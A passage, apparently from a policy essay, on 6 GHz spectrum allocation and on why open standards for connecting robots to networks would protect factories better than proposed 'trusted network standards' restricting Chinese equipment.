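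Part of this plan may be working. In 2025 Brazil, India and countries across the EU signaled that they would follow China in using the upper part of the 6 GHz band for mobile networks, while the United States has reserved the whole band for Wi-Fi. Chinese suppliers, as well as Ericsson and Nokia, will have a larger market for equipment that uses these frequencies.

Goujon and colleagues want the United States and its allies to respond with "trusted network standards" that restrict Chinese equipment. These standards would also be compulsory gateways, and would work because governments enforced them. They would do little to protect a factory that already depended on Chinese robots and a Chinese network. Open standards for connecting robots to networks would protect it better, because the factory could then replace either one without replacing both.
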